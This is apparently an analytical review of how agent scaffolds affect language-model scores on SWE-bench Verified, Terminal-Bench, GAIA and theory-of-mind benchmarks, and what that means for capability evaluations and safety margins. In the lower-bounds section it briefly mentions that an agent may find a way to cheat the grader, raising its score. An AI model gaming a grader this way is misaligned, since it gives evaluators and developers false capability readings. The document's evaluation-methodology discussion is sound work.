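Guo and colleagues call the first possibility internalisation. Developers train a model in interactive environments and reward it for completing tasks, so it learns to plan, call tools, check its work and recover from errors. Guo and colleagues expect more of the short-term behaviour to move into the weights, but software will still have to provide access to the environment, such as a terminal for running tests, store the state of the task and enforce safety limits.

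Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain as important as they are now or become more important. They think it less likely that future models will build whatever tools they need. They also suspect that good scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, though they say their data can't show this.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that no model upgrade can make up for missing feedback, because a model learns that a command failed only if the scaffold passes the error on. This is true, but even mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, passes errors on. The disagreement is about whether any scaffolding beyond this basic loop will keep raising scores.

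### Narrower gaps on SWE-bench Verified

Guo and colleagues collected published scores for the same models in different scaffolds. The table leaves out developers' own closed scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffolds | Lowest and highest score | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2%, 38.8% | 15.6 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6%, 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8%, 63.2% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
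| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9%, 72.4% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 3 | 73.2%, 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |

The gap shrinks in log-odds as well as in points, so the ceiling at 100% can't be the whole explanation. But the sets of scaffolds differ, and the last row combines two models. Its lowest score is from Opus 4, while the other two are from Opus 4.5 and differ by only four issues out of 500.

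The evidence for the early end of the trend is also weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33.6% is dated 20 June 2024, so it almost certainly comes from an older version of the model than the October 2024 release behind other scores in that row. Without it, the model's scores run from 49.0% to 53.6%, a gap of 0.18 in log-odds, smaller than the gap for Opus. The lowest GPT-4o score also comes from SWE-agent. Some of the narrowing may therefore have happened because weak scaffolds fell out of use, rather than because models depend less on scaffolding.

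A fairer test uses the same two scaffolds for every model. Guo and colleagues report scores for three models in mini-SWE-agent and in a version of SWE-agent with a command line and editing tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 0.27 |

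The benefit of the richer scaffold falls with each stronger model, as the first prediction implies. The decline could be chance, because each gap has a standard error of about 0.13 if the runs were independent. The runs may also have used different reasoning settings. Finally, models may have seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, and a model that has memorized a fix needs little help finding the bug.

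### Wide gaps on other benchmarks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent tasks to complete through a command line and checks the result with a test script. Its public leaderboard shows no narrowing. These are the lowest and highest scores that Guo and colleagues report for four models:

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) | 0.65 |
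| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 1.02 |

If anything, the gaps between the best and worst scaffolds are larger for newer models. This may be partly an artefact, because the range tends to grow as more teams submit results, and many teams tune their scaffolds to this benchmark. Speed also affects scores because every task has a time limit. Opus 4.6 ran out of time in 18.2% of its trials in Terminus 2 but 7.9% in Meta-Harness, even though Meta-Harness fed it almost ten times as much text.

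*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* directly tested whether stronger models need less scaffolding. Its author, Jason Starace, predicted before collecting data that the strongest models would have the smallest gaps. Excluding attempts that ended in the software fault, the gaps for Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 25, 13 and 3 points on the easier level 1 questions, as he predicted. On level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28 points, and he rejected the prediction.

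The level 2 result is less clear than it looks, because ReAct had different tools. The gap in log-odds between the other two scaffolds, counting every attempt, was 0.94 for Haiku, 0.71 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 0.3 for the other three models. Haiku, the weakest model, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as predicted, but Gemini, one of the strongest, was the second most sensitive.

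The difference between the two levels suggests that how much a scaffold helps depends on how hard the task is for the model. A strong model may need little help with easy questions but still benefit from a better scaffold on hard ones. This would also fit the contrast between SWE-bench Verified, where the best models have little left to solve, and Terminal-Bench. It is only a hypothesis, but if it holds, users who give stronger models harder work will still need good scaffolds.

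### Scaffolds that models build

Models can now build the scaffolds that people used to write by hand. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tasks came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, which means reasoning about what other people know, believe and want.

The builder model received instructions, a sample program for calling GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 questions with their answers. It wrote a scaffold, ran it on those questions, studied the errors and revised it, usually about five times. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions, most of which the builder had never seen.

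| Set-up | Average over the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, simple prompt | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a larger model, simple prompt | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffolds it built for itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |

Every scaffold beat the simple prompt. Stronger models generally built better scaffolds, and so did models that reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds averaged 71.1% when it built them at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.6% at its highest. But GPT-5.4-mini gained 19 points from scaffolds it built itself, so a good part of the improvement didn't need a stronger model.

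The baseline may be unfairly low. On the MMToM-QA benchmark, which offers two options per question, GPT-5.4-mini scored only 41.2% with the simple prompt. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have been systematically wrong or given many answers that the scoring program couldn't read. All 57 scaffolds enforced an answer format, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

Much of the remaining gain came from ordinary code. Of the 57 scaffolds, 95% sent each benchmark's questions to a procedure written for that benchmark. Just over half included code that worked out some answers without relying on the model's judgement, while only three took a vote among several replies. GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% on BigToM, but its questions follow templates regular enough to turn into rules, so the score reflects the builder and the benchmark more than GPT-5.4-mini's ability.

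Five of the builders also made scaffolds for Gemini-3.5-flash, which was much stronger to begin with. The table shows scores without and with a scaffold, averaged over the same builders.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% → 89% | 49% → 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% → 73% | 82% → 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% → 70% | 75% → 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% → 71% | 98% → 96% |

Gemini improved greatly on BigToM, where it had started at chance, and did slightly worse on the two benchmarks where it was already strongest. This is consistent with the idea that scaffolds help when a task is hard for the model, and shows that an unnecessary scaffold can do some harm.

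Agentic Harness Engineering automatically searches for a better scaffold by repeatedly editing it, using detailed records of the agent's runs, while keeping the model fixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They call gains of this kind "double-digit", but that is true here only in relative terms (about 10.5%). The absolute gain is 7.3 percentage points, or six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

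The gains from Qian and colleagues' scaffolds clearly carried over to new questions from the same four benchmarks, where the scaffolds scored only about 2 points below their best results on the 195 practice questions. But rules written for BigToM's templates are useless for a different kind of question. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that scaffolds from Agentic Harness Engineering also helped models from other companies. That is useful evidence about transfer to new models, but not to new tasks. A stronger test would be to build a scaffold on some benchmarks and score it on others that the builder had never seen.

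### Training a model in its developer's scaffold

A developer can also fit the model to the scaffold. The scaffold supplies much of the context in which the model chooses each action, including tool descriptions, the layout of results and summaries of earlier steps. Reinforcement learning inside one scaffold therefore rewards actions that succeed in the contexts it produces, and the model adapts to the scaffold's commands and formats. The developer can then adjust the scaffold to suit the new model and train again.

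Outside developers can adapt a scaffold to a closed model, but they can't train the model to suit the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think joint training could strengthen the largest companies. A model trained this way might perform worse than its predecessor in other people's scaffolds, so each new release could harm some products built on it.

The evidence for a large benefit from joint training is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the developer's closed scaffold beat the best open one by 3.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, but by only 0.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger leads to the scaffolds' design, but the runs may also have differed in reasoning settings or budgets. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 did best in OpenAI's own Codex CLI, while Opus 4.6 did worst in Anthropic's Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro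 did worst in Google's Gemini CLI. The last two results would be surprising if joint training gave a strong general advantage, even allowing for rival scaffolds tuned to the benchmark.

Qian and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, although of a different skill. Their builders worked either in Cursor, which the researchers treated as neutral, or in a coding tool from the builder's own developer. Scaffolds built in the developer's tool scored an average of 1.3 points higher over eight comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

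### Test scores as lower bounds

S(M, h) is the true success rate of model M in set-up h, which includes the prompt, the tools and the scaffold. The best the model can do is the maximum of S(M, h) over all possible set-ups. A tester tries only a few set-ups, and the true rate in any of them is a lower bound on this maximum. METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

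A measured score can exceed the true success rate if the run was lucky, the model had seen the answers, or the agent found a way to cheat the grader. If a tester rules those out, a success shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that it couldn't in that set-up. Developers' safety frameworks typically call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches some level of capability, so a test that underestimates the model could delay them.

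Published research often omits the details readers need to judge how tight the bound is. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, using the full text of 4,766. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

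The models were often old as well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best model tested in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best one then available. That is about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The figure depends heavily on estimated test dates, because most papers don't give theirs. Among 746 papers that did, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit didn't rerun any of the studies, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better model or set-up.

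### Two levels of elicitation in a forecast

Forecasts have the same problem, since a trend in test scores depends on the scaffolds used. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore made two forecasts in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best public scores from leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold reached 62.2%.

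Each forecast has two steps. The first fits a straight line from a model's release date x to its Elo rating E, a score based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies. The second fits an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score:

E = cx + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(eE + f)))

The low and high forecasts fit e and f to different data, so they follow different curves. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. They expected scores to reach 90% in March 2026 on the high curve and in January 2028 on the low one. By this estimate, better elicitation was worth almost two years of model progress.

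Guo and colleagues' table allows a rough check of those predictions. Claude Opus 4.5, which was available by January 2026, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's own scaffold. The simple scaffold did far better than Pimpale and colleagues predicted, and the best score fell short of their high forecast. The gap between the two scores was about 4 points, compared with the 33 they had forecast.

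This is better evidence that models learn through training to do what scaffolds do than the trend for Claude models alone, because the forecast came before the result. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for the new reasoning models. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in mini-SWE-agent, so part of what an elaborate scaffold once added could now come from the model itself. Still, mini-SWE-agent isn't the scaffold they used, and training on the benchmark's own tasks could have raised the scores with both scaffolds.

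On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for January 2026 were much closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because few people had tried to get high scores on it. A small gap between low and high scores can therefore mean that elicitation has little left to add, or that nobody has worked hard at it yet.

### How much effort is enough, and what margin to add

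Evaluators cannot keep tuning a scaffold indefinitely. METR tuned scaffolds more for some models than for others, so it relied partly on judgement about where more tuning would help. Plotting score against token budget is a more systematic check, since a model whose score is still rising steeply has not reached its limit. AISI's protocol treats elicitation as an experiment in its own right. Using separate questions for tuning and scoring guards against choosing a set-up that did well by chance.

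Evaluators can't tell from a flat spending curve or a separate set of test questions whether a different scaffold would do better. Starace recommends running at least one alternative, which takes few resources compared with the whole evaluation and can show that a score depends heavily on the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing a product's own scaffold to estimate how the product will perform, and running several scaffolds and taking the best result to estimate the most a model can do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every score published with a description of its scaffold, and want evaluators either to use one fixed scaffold for all models or to test every model with every scaffold.

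An evaluator who can't try everything could add a safety margin to the measured score, but past gaps don't predict well how large it should be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% is a shift of 1.21 in log-odds. Adding that shift to Opus 4.5's 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent gives 92%, well above the 80.9% it scored with Anthropic's scaffold. A margin in percentage points would be worse, since adding 29 points to 76.8% gives more than 100%.

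A margin based on Opus 4.5, whose own gap was only 0.25, would instead be too small. Suppose a tester had measured Opus 4.6 at 58.0% on Terminal-Bench in Claude Code and added 0.25. The upper estimate would be 64%, yet the same model reached 76.4% in Meta-Harness. A margin should therefore come from similar tasks and models, and it should be wider where few people have tried to raise the score.

The margin also has to last as long as the model is in use. Scaffolds built by other models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average on one group of tasks from 49% to as much as 91% without changing its weights. An evaluation before release can test only existing scaffolds, and later models may build better ones. Evaluators can repeat the test as scaffolds improve, but if a developer has published a model's weights, a higher score may come too late to restrict access.
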